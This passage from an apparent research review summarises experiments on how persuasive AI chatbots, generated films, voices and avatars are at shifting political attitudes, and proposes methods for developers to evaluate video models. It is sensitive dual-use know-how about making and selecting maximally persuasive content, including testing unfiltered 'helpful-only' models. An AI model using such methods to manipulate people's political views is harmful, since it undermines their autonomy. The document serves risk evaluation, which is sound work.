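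The amount of information chatbots provide is still the best-supported explanation for how they change political opinions, but telling them to "use facts" does not reliably increase it. None of this work establishes whether facts are as persuasive in a film. The nurse's story, for example, might be much more persuasive in a film that shows her face than as a paragraph in a chat window.

### Chatbots against expert debaters

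*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the role of information. The study compared chatbots with human persuaders and collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was human. The active control was a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models also outperformed ordinary participants by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

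Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

In the first contest, the AI answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then made the AI write messages of about the same length at about the same speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6.

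Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. However, the restriction changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Readers who face 300 words at a time may also have less opportunity to object.

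The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied. In a film test, asking viewers whether they felt deceived is therefore no substitute for fact-checking the script.

### How much of the shift lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed political issues, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

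In the *Science* experiments, which had an earlier follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The models, issues and participants differed, so the two results can't be combined into a single curve of how the effect fades over time, but both suggest that most of the shift fades. This matters less to someone who needs the effect to last only a few days, such as until a council vote that week.

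Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still visible after months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. This eases a worry about all experiments of this kind, but it doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was sincere. An immediate rating may combine a small lasting change with a larger one that fades within a week.

### Signing and giving

People can give a rating without committing to anything, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and then saw the same petition.

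A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are much larger than the 5 or 6 points in Google DeepMind's policy studies. The choice of control group probably explains part of the difference, since DeepMind's had read one-sided arguments. The instructions also differed, with the model in the petition experiments instructed to get a signature while DeepMind's argued about the policy.

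The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign, with an effect on signing of 16.2 points. That effect was 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, and 21.2 points for helping people plan exactly when and how they would act.

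Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but with only eight strategies, their estimate of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The pattern among participants is more informative. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A film could therefore leave attitude ratings unchanged and still lead supporters to attend the council meeting, and a test without a behavioural task would record no effect.

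The debater study ended with a test of real giving, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

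### Chatbots against campaign videos

Of these comparisons, only the one by Chen and colleagues includes video. In two survey experiments, they tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 Americans. In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state college fees. Others chatted with an AI that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched a nonpolitical video.

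The human video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. This difference doesn't show that text is more persuasive than video, because the chatbots also presented more material and could answer objections. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, several times as many as a person can speak in a minute.

The same experiment was supposed to include a video against raising the minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. Chen and colleagues moved those people into the control group and used an estimate for the video from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. Anyone who tests videos online should record whether each one played.

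Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of participants and Grok 4 shifted 10.7%. The ranking covers only 2025 models and two issues, but it shows that the procedure can detect differences between models. A developer could use the procedure to compare a new video model with the previous version.

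### Outside a paid survey

Researchers pay participants for their attention. Conversations in the debater study typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would volunteer to argue about tax with a chatbot for that long. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use these models, and argues that there is still no evidence of mass persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder than the experiments might suggest.

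The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody randomly assigns chatbots to voters during an election, and a two-point shift would be impossible to separate from everything else that moves opinion. Attention is still a problem, though it may be a smaller one for film, since watching a two-minute clip takes less effort than typing replies and social networks play clips automatically. But viewers can also swipe away after three seconds, while participants in a forced-exposure experiment have to keep watching.

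### Adapting the procedure to film

Like Google DeepMind's safety threshold, the study by Akbulut and colleagues covers direct conversations with a model, not material that someone makes with AI for others to watch. The same experimental logic applies to testing a film, but what happens during the exposure is different.

The dose, meaning how much persuasive material each participant receives, changes most. An unrestricted chatbot in the debater study wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (an average of 6.5 replies of 294 words each). Reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take almost 13 minutes. At that rate, the two-minute housing film fits about 300 words. This is closer to the roughly 350 words written by the slowed-down AI, which still matched the coached debaters' effect of 9.7 points.

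Unlike a film, however, the slowed-down AI could still answer its partner, so the single written message in the *Science* study may be a better precedent. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read 200 words by GPT-4.5 without any conversation. The message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a full conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. Neither figure is enough to predict the housing film's effect, because pictures and sound may add to the words' effect or distract from them.

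Chatbots also write something new for each participant, so a study with 1,000 conversations samples 1,000 attempts at persuasion, while a study that shows 1,000 people the same film tests only that film.

| Part of the experiment | In the text studies | For a generated film |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The same 0–100 questions before and after | Unchanged |
| Randomisation | Software assigns each participant to a condition | Unchanged |
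| Behavioural task | Real petition, donation or investment choice | Unchanged, with the same offer to every participant |
| Control | Neutral chat, one-sided cards or no conversation | Redesign: an unrelated film of equal length, plus a comparison that isolates the medium |
| Dose | Number of replies, words and claims | Redesign: fix the running time, and record spoken words, on-screen text and claims |
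| Turn-taking | Participants must reply, which shows that they are following | Redesign: log playback and add questions about the content; keep live replies only for avatars and world models |
| Cue coding | Share of written replies with at least one of eight cues | Redesign: code scenes instead of replies, and add definitions for images, music and editing |
| Variety of material | A new conversation for each participant | Redesign: many films per condition |

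## Making and screening the test material

A chatbot writes its test material during the conversation, but someone has to make a film before the experiment starts. A developer could type one sentence into a video model and test the result, which shows roughly what ordinary users will post. The developer could also pay a campaign professional to work on the film for a week, to see what a motivated campaigner could achieve with the same model.

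### Typical output and strongest output

Testing only a model's typical output can miss how persuasive it is when instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared text models that discussed a political topic naturally with models instructed to argue for one side. The instructed models shifted participants' stances considerably. The natural discussions had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand was worth finding.

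People can also strengthen the material by choosing among drafts. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* summarises three experiments that Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues ran with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Some participants read messages straight from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and others read messages that people had picked from a set. Testing both kinds separates the effect of the model's writing from the effect of human selection.

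Before anyone makes a test film, the developer should write down who will write the prompts, how long they will have, how many films they may generate, and whether they can edit. To test typical output, the developer could ask 40 members of the public for one prompt each and keep the first complete film from each prompt. To test the strongest output, it could give ten campaign professionals a day and 50 attempts each, with a prize for the film that shifts viewers' attitudes most. Both tests need more than one writer, because otherwise the result would depend on one person's skill as well as on the model.

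The films also depend on whether the production filters are on. Leaving them on tests what the public can get, while turning them off tests what someone might get by defeating them. A developer could make the unfiltered films with a "helpful-only" version of its model, like the one OpenAI used for Sora 2, but outside researchers can usually test only the filtered product.

Researchers should count the prompts that the filters block. Suppose the filters block 40 of 100 requests, and the films made from the other 60 move viewers by 4 points on average. If each blocked request counts as no effect, the average is 2.4 points per request. If the researchers replaced the 40 blocked requests with tamer ones without reporting it, their results would no longer describe the original 100 requests.

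### Topics that limit harm

Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they looked for low-level harms. They reason that small effects on individuals can add up to a large effect on a society. A film test can follow the same rule by using accurate figures and a modest local issue, such as the apartment proposal.

An invented council member is a better subject for test clips than a real politician, whose reputation the clips could damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which fabricated clips reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage, so a debrief at the end of an experiment might not either.

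Using invented people and places probably makes persuasion look easier than it is, because viewers have no party loyalty or earlier knowledge to set against a film about a town that doesn't exist. One solution is to test some films about invented topics and others about real but less divisive policies, and to report the two sets separately.

### Why one clip says little about a model

Suppose a model's housing films move viewers by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between films. About one film in six would then move viewers by less than 3 points, and another one in six by more than 7. A researcher who shows a single film to 10,000 people will know that film's effect very precisely, but won't know whether it was one of the weak ones, because adding viewers doesn't reduce the variation between films.

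*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on foreign policy attitudes, compared one AI-generated video with several written versions. The video did no better than a long text, but this result is limited because a second video from the same generator might have done better or worse.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, sampled much more widely, generating 720 messages with 24 text models on 10 American political issues. They ran the experiment with 25,982 people. Each model produced an average of 30 messages, three per issue, and each message had at most about 36 readers on average. That is too few to learn much about any single message, but the full sample was large enough to compare the models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

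A developer could build a similar set of 100 films by having five prompt writers cover both sides of 10 issues. The writers' budget determines which films enter the set, and nobody at the company selects among them afterwards. Researchers may want to discard a film with a technical fault, such as a character's face changing halfway through, but they should set the rule for such faults in advance and report how many films they removed under it.

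### Changing one feature at a time

AI video generators give researchers more control over test material than filming an actor does. An actor who records the same speech twice, once formally and once casually, will also change her pace and expression. Sui (2026), in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, used AI-generated video to keep a candidate's face, voice and message the same while varying the visual style and the "relational script", meaning wording that tries to build a personal bond with the viewer.

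Strategists in both main American parties urge candidates to film themselves the way influencers do, so that voters will feel close to them. In Sui's two preregistered experiments, neither an informal style nor personal wording made the candidate seem closer, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

Sui also analysed 16,572 Instagram Reels from state legislative candidates and found that those with informal visuals tended to get more engagement. A developer who used the number of likes to find the most persuasive videos would therefore have favoured a style that made candidates look worse.

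The same design could test a manipulative cue by comparing two versions of the housing film that differ only in whether they include an invented eviction scene. Results from chats are harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues coded the strategies in their conversations, calls to action were associated with larger attitude shifts and argumentative framing with smaller ones, but the chatbots may have called for action only after the person had started to agree.

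The main risk is that the generator changes more than the researchers asked for. A new accent might come with a younger face or warmer light. Before the experiment, a separate group of people could rate both versions of each video or scene for realism, attractiveness and tone, and the researchers could drop pairs that differ in ways they didn't intend. The researchers also need several faces, because an effect that appears with one face may not appear with another.

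### AI judges

Testing 100 films on people is expensive, so developers have reason to look for a cheaper way to screen them. One option is a multimodal AI judge, a model that takes in video and sound and labels features of each scene, such as appeals to fear. To be useful for screening, its labels must match those of careful human coders and predict how much viewers' attitudes change.

AI judges' agreement with human coders varies a lot from task to task. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, reports that an AI judge agreed with two human coders on 92% and 90% of labels. Such percentages can make a judge look better than it is. On the label "validation", the judge and coder agreed in all 19 cases, but each gave the same answer for every case, so the figure doesn't show whether the judge could tell one case from another.

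*Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) had AI judges decide whether a written explanation captured the implied meaning of a video. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with a human 68% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, and the open model Qwen3-Omni agreed 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges very rarely preferred the explanation that the human thought was worse. Most disagreements were about whether an explanation was good enough, so a judge like this may be more useful for ranking films than for passing or failing them.

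Labelling errors can also lead to wrong conclusions about what persuades. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, compared AI labels with human labels for more than 10,000 video advertisements. Off-the-shelf models labelled some kinds of features badly. When the researchers used those labels to estimate which features improved consumers' ratings, some estimated effects were statistically significant in the wrong direction. Training a model on the human labels removed most of the problem.

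Models are particularly weak at judging emotion. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that they were much worse at scoring the sentiment of political speech from video than from text, and worse still at rating speakers' emotional arousal.

Even perfect labels might not predict attitude change, since Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link in text between how often manipulative cues appear and their effect. A developer could instead ask the judge how persuasive a film is. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogenPVG* when evaluating a system that makes persuasive videos automatically, and they also collected reactions from real viewers.

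The study compared 432 videos from six systems. People rated their attitude from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after watching a video, giving 864 measured changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed the same videos while role-playing viewers who started at each point on the scale.

| System | Average change, real viewers | Simulated viewer starting at 3 (neutral) | Simulated viewer starting at 4 |
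|---|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | 0.60 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| AutoPVG | 0.44 | 1.45 | 0.93 |
| DirectPVG | 0.35 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| VideoGen | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| MM-StoryAgent | 0.24 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Anim-Director | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.73 |

Human viewers and the AI judge both ranked the three systems built for persuasion above the three built for other purposes, but they disagreed about the order of the lower three.

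The judge predicted that a neutral viewer of a CogenPVG video would move 1.59 points, most of the way to strong agreement, but real viewers moved 0.60 points on average. Real viewers' mixed starting positions are unlikely to explain the gap. The judge predicted no change only for viewers who already strongly agreed, so about 40% of real viewers would have had to start there to bring its average prediction down to 0.60. That seems implausible, because half the videos argued for one side of each topic and half for the other. The human figures are also simple before-and-after changes, so the treatment effects could be smaller.

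The judge was even less useful for detecting small differences. Xiao and colleagues made three weaker versions of CogenPVG by removing some of its quality checks. People's average persuasiveness ratings for the four versions ranged from 3.17 to 3.76 out of 5, while the judge's ranged only from 4.67 to 4.80. People rated the full version the most memorable of the four, but the judge rated it the least memorable.

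### Simulated viewers

Xiao and colleagues gave their simulated viewers a starting attitude. Other researchers have tried to imitate particular people. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 673 American adults watch short Instagram videos from a set of 120 and rate how arousing, dramatic and novel they were. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni each participant's profile and the same videos, and had the models predict the ratings.

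Agreement between a person and their simulated counterpart was 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was only 0.29, so one person's reactions are a poor predictor of another's, but the models' predictions were worse. Gemini's scores were too low, averaging 2.66 out of 7 against 3.51 for people, and Qwen's clustered near the middle of the scale. Showing Gemini three worked examples raised its agreement to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 0.07.

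The outcome there was sensory engagement, which is not an attitude. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing persuasion, using real commercials and mailers for windows and doors. The researchers interviewed 293 consumers and built a simulated "twin" of each one. Twins based on the full interview predicted ratings with an accuracy of about 0.74, against about 0.73 for twins based on demographics alone. The twins also reasoned more deliberately than the people they imitated, especially about images and video. Along with the poor result from step-by-step reasoning, this suggests that the models may be assessing a film as an argument, while viewers simply react to it.

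With text, researchers have compared, person by person, real changes of opinion with those simulated by language models. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments about subjects such as universal basic income. Given each person's actual starting opinion, five of the six models showed no clear bias in the average final opinion. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from a profile, all six failed. None of them could reproduce which comments people found convincing, an ability a developer needs when choosing among films.

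The strongest evidence for simulation comes from predicting whole experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 real treatment effects. In the version later published in *Nature*, the predicted effects were systematically too large. QUT, an Australian university, warned in its account of the results that simulated respondents are no direct substitute for real people.

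A correlation of 0.85 across many unrelated experiments doesn't mean that a model can rank 20 similar films, because it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to tell a film that shifts attitudes by 5 points from one that shifts them by 6.

Training models on earlier results may improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the spread of human answers 36% better. A developer that kept the data from its film tests could try the same with video.

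### Expert forecasts

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found little support for relying on campaign professionals to predict which films will work. They collected 172 written political messages and asked practitioners and members of the public to predict which were more persuasive. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

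The messages in that study were text, but campaigns have had the same difficulty with human-made video. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had commissioned on their own advertisements. The advertisements differed slightly but meaningfully in persuasiveness, and common theories of persuasion were of limited help in predicting which would work. Experts are still useful for writing prompts, because a professional can make a strong film without being able to tell which of two strong films is better.

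Predictions can also supplement human data instead of replacing it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when this makes an estimate more precise and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. In a simple version, an AI judge predicts an average effect of 9 points across 500 films, and researchers show a random 50 of them to people. If the judge predicted an average of 8.5 points for those 50 but people moved by 5, it overshot by 3.5 points, so the corrected estimate for all 500 films is 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 points. The correction works even if the judge is biased, but it saves little money if the judge's predictions bear little relation to people's reactions.

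### The best of twenty pilot clips

None of these screens can yet reliably pick the strongest film, so a developer who wants to test the strongest output will need a pilot study with people. If the developer tests 20 films on 100 viewers each and picks the one with the largest average effect, that average will almost certainly be higher than the film's true effect.

Suppose, for example, that all 20 films have the same true effect of 5 points. Each pilot estimate still includes some chance error. If viewers' attitude changes have a standard deviation of 16 points, an average over 100 viewers has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 16 / √100 = 1.6 points. The highest of 20 such estimates is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true effect, so the top-scoring film would appear to have an effect of 5 + 1.87 × 1.6, or about 8 points. With only 25 viewers per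 film, the apparent effect would be about 11 points.

In practice some films shift attitudes more than others, so suppose that true effects vary between films with a standard deviation of 2 points. The pilot estimates then vary because of both true differences and luck, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.6²), or about 2.56 points. On average, the winning film would have an estimated effect of about 9.8 points and a true effect of about 7.9. The pilot was worthwhile because it found a film almost 3 points better than average, but it overstated that film's effect by nearly 2 points.

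The developer should test the chosen film again on viewers who took no part in the pilot. Their ratings had no influence on the choice, so their average is not inflated by it. Adding the pilot viewers to enlarge the sample would bring back part of this inflation. The developer should also report how many films the pilot covered and their average effect, since a campaigner who makes only one film can expect that average rather than the chosen film's effect.

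The same arithmetic can be used to evaluate a cheap screen, such as an AI judge. If the judge's scores correlated at 0.38 with the true effects of these films, the film it scored highest out of 20 would be about 1.4 points better than average, compared with 2.9 for the human pilot and 3.7 for a perfect choice. (The 0.38 is Gemini's correlation with individual ratings in the study by Shrestha and colleagues, and nobody has established the equivalent figure for attitude change.) That might justify using a judge to cut 200 films down to 20 before the pilot, but not skipping the pilot.

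### Interactive worlds

Two people could start outside the nurse's building in a world model, and one could spend the two minutes listening to her in the kitchen while the other looks at parked cars. Published experiments on attitude change in generated worlds are hard to find, so the nearest precedent is the chat experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, which fixed the model's hidden instructions and a minimum conversation length but let the conversations differ.

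Researchers could standardise a visit to the nurse's street in a similar way:

- Every session uses the same model version, starting description and starting position.
- Every participant gets the same time limit and the same task, such as finding the nurse and asking her three questions.
- Software records the screen, sound, key presses, typed requests and delays.

The main comparison should include everyone assigned to the world, whatever they did there, because participants who talk to the nurse were probably already more sympathetic than those who walk past her. To find out whether the conversation itself has an effect, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by starting half the participants in her kitchen and half at the far end of the street.

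Researchers could take a random sample of 50 recorded sessions and show each one to 20 new participants as an ordinary film. With several viewers per recording, they could estimate how much the effect depends on the path a session took. Comparing these viewers with the people who steered the same sessions would show what control adds. Recordings are also cheap to reuse, whereas 500 live two-minute sessions in Genie 4 would cost roughly $6,050.

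AI agents could explore many more paths and might find scenes that break the rules or become incoherent. They are less suited to predicting where people will go or how a visit will change them. A visit to a generated world involves many rounds of action and response, and Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which simulated opinions become less realistic with each round.

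## Choosing the comparison: what video, voice and avatars add to text

Once a developer has its films, it has to decide what the comparison group will see. The housing film could shift attitudes far more than a film about gardening but barely more than a good leaflet. The first comparison measures the film's overall effect, and the second measures what video adds to text.

### Four comparisons for one film

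Suppose researchers show the generated housing film to a group of residents, and their average support for the apartments rises by 8 points. Four more groups, formed at random from the same pool, see something else. The numbers below are made up.

| What the comparison group sees | Its rise in support | Generated film minus comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated film about gardening | 3 | 5 | Total effect of the film |
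| A transcript of the housing film | 6 | 2 | Medium effect |
| The same script, shot by a crew with an actress | 9 | −1 | Effect of AI production |
| The generated film with a label saying that AI made it | 7 | 1 | What the film loses through disclosure |

A regulator who worries about an AI-generated film's overall influence needs its total effect, which can be estimated by comparing its viewers with people who watch a film about gardening. Showing the comparison group no message would also estimate the total effect, but that group wouldn't spend the same time and effort as the film's viewers.

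The transcript helps a developer find out whether a video model poses a risk that text models don't already pose. In the example, the words account for 3 of the 5 points (6 − 3), and the pictures and sound add the other 2. The transcript has to describe the pictures too. If the film shows the nurse waiting for a bus at 5 a.m. without anyone mentioning it, a record of the speech alone would leave out part of the argument and make the medium effect look too large.

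Campaigners would not hand out a transcript with stage directions, though, so the researchers should add a group that reads an opinion article on the same subject. This would show whether a campaign gains anything by making a film instead of an article.

Google DeepMind's safety framework implies a human-made film as the baseline. Using the same script for both films isolates the effect of the production method. But a local campaign that can't afford a crew would otherwise have filmed the nurse on a phone, so a comparison at equal cost may be closer to its real choice. The generated film could easily shift attitudes more than the phone recording but a point less than the professional version.

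The labelled version tests a disclosure rule. Researchers should ask viewers afterwards whether they noticed the label, but keep those who missed it in the analysis. Dropping them would make the labelled group more attentive than the group it is compared with.

### Believing a clip and agreeing with it

The best evidence comparing videos with their transcripts comes from human-made video. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. One used 48 professional political advertisements on issues such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19.

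For each of three or four messages, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the key visuals, or see nothing. The same person might watch an advertisement about wages and read one about healthcare, so 7,609 people provided 26,584 observations.

Participants rated belief and agreement separately. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for instance, they rated how sure they were that Sanders had actually said it and how much they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

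| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video minus transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript minus nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

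Video made people more confident than text did that the event had happened, but its advantage in changing their minds was about a third as large. Across the clips, video's largest advantage in agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. The researchers found no consistent differences by age, party or political knowledge.

If ratings of the apartment proposal had a standard deviation of 25 points, these results imply that reading the film's transcript would move people by about 2 to 3.5 points, and watching the film would move them 2 to 3 points more. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that their transcripts were less compelling than ordinary political writing. If so, video would have an even smaller advantage over a good article.

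The advertisement experiment also left out many people. Of the 7,982 who agreed to take part, only 4,629 passed the checks that they could and would watch a video with sound, so the results describe people who pay at least that much attention.

A more serious problem with applying these results to AI is that the clips were authentic. If video makes a viewer more confident that Sanders said something he did say, her belief becomes more accurate. The same gain in belief from the housing film would mean that more people believed an invented story about a nurse who can't pay her rent. A developer should therefore report belief in invented events as a separate result, even when support for the apartments barely changes.

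### Length and detail

*Let's Get Reel* shows how easily a poorly chosen text comparison can make a video look more effective than it is. The foreign policy experiment compared its AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a vignette (a short written description of the situation). The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences, but it produced neither. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images.

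All three longer versions, including plain text without pictures or sound, did better than the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness. Length or detail is therefore a likelier explanation than the medium. If the researchers had compared the video only with the vignette, the traditional format for such surveys, video would have looked like the better medium. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and detail, because a longer text both takes more time and contains more detail. An effect of detail would fit the chatbot studies, in which conversations with more checkable claims tended to move opinion further.

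The transcript for the housing film should therefore include all of the roughly 300 spoken words. If researchers compared the film with a 40-word summary, they would attribute any effect of the missing 260 words to the medium.

Two formats can be statistically indistinguishable without being equal, because a study can easily miss an advantage as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues measured, especially if it uses a single video.

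Video may also be less persuasive than text. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text or video games. The suggested explanation is that readers have to keep imagining the scene, while viewers take in pictures almost automatically. If so, the ease of watching video could both help and hinder persuasion.

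### What a voice contributes

Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University ran the largest voice experiment considered here, published in *PNAS* in 2026. About 4,300 American adults talked on the phone with an AI that tried to change their minds about government spending on national defence or on aid to the poor. According to the research group's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, every AI caller used the same prompt and was randomly assigned a male- or female-sounding voice.

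Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (2026) describes the measure as combining three questions, such as whether the spending should rise or fall. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, reports that the calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices, with GPT-4o composing the replies. Participants knew beforehand they would be talking to an AI.

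On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's side. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall, but people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The study also reports a small penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but this finding is exploratory and needs another test before anyone relies on it.

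The experiment isolates one feature of a voice. It can't show what a voice adds to text, because no participants read or typed the same arguments. A developer could adapt it by giving another group a text chat with the same model and prompt.

*The AI's Poker Face* hints that speech might matter. A voice conversation with an AI shifted opinions relative to a control group even when the AI had no instruction to persuade. The shift was 0.37 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.96 and 0.38 in the two conditions that gave the AI a stance. In earlier research, undirected political discussions with text models had no detectable effect. Voice could explain the difference, but so could the topics, models and participants, which also differed.

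Evidence on AI narration against human narration is thinner. Besides OpenAI's GPT-4o study, there is Grow Progress' *Case Study*, in which a company that tests political messages put four voiceovers on the same advertisement about drug prices:

| Voiceover | Democratic vote choice | Trust in Democrats on prescription drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Human, female | +9 | +9 |
| Human, male | +7 | +7 |
| AI, female | +1 | +4 |
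| AI, male | +9 | +13 |

A vendor's case study is weak evidence about AI voices in general, but it illustrates well why a test needs several of them. The company would have concluded that AI narration was at least as good as human narration if it had tested only the male AI voice, and that AI narration hardly worked if it had tested only the female one.

Campaigners can also tailor the voice to each listener. Nautilus' *The dangers of AI voice clones* describes research from the *Journal of Marketing Research* in which people found voices similar to their own more persuasive. Cloning software needs only seconds of audio, so an experiment that uses one narrator for everyone could understate the effect of a film tailored to each viewer.

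### Avatars that answer back

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message, even in plain text. A transcript is therefore a poor comparison for a live avatar, because the difference between them would include the effect of conversation. The medium effect of an avatar is how much more persuasive it is than a text chatbot with the same instructions.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared voiced avatars with a text chatbot in a study of 576 Americans. Participants talked about sustainability for at least five minutes with one of four avatars or the chatbot, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulated versions of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman.

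Before and after, participants chose between two equally priced versions of four household products, one with less packaging than the other. They didn't buy or receive anything. They also rated their environmental attitudes from 1 to 7. The table shows each group's difference from the group that had no conversation, after adjustment for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

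| Conversation partner | Sustainable choices (0–4) | Environmental attitude (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.36* |
| Greta Thunberg avatar | +0.61* | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson avatar | +0.48* | +0.14 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40* | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

All four avatars increased sustainable choices, by roughly 40 to 60 extra choices per 100 participants, and all four also beat the text chatbot. Only the whale changed attitudes relative to no conversation. (The two celebrity avatars did beat the text chatbot on attitudes, helped a little by the chatbot group's slightly negative estimate.)

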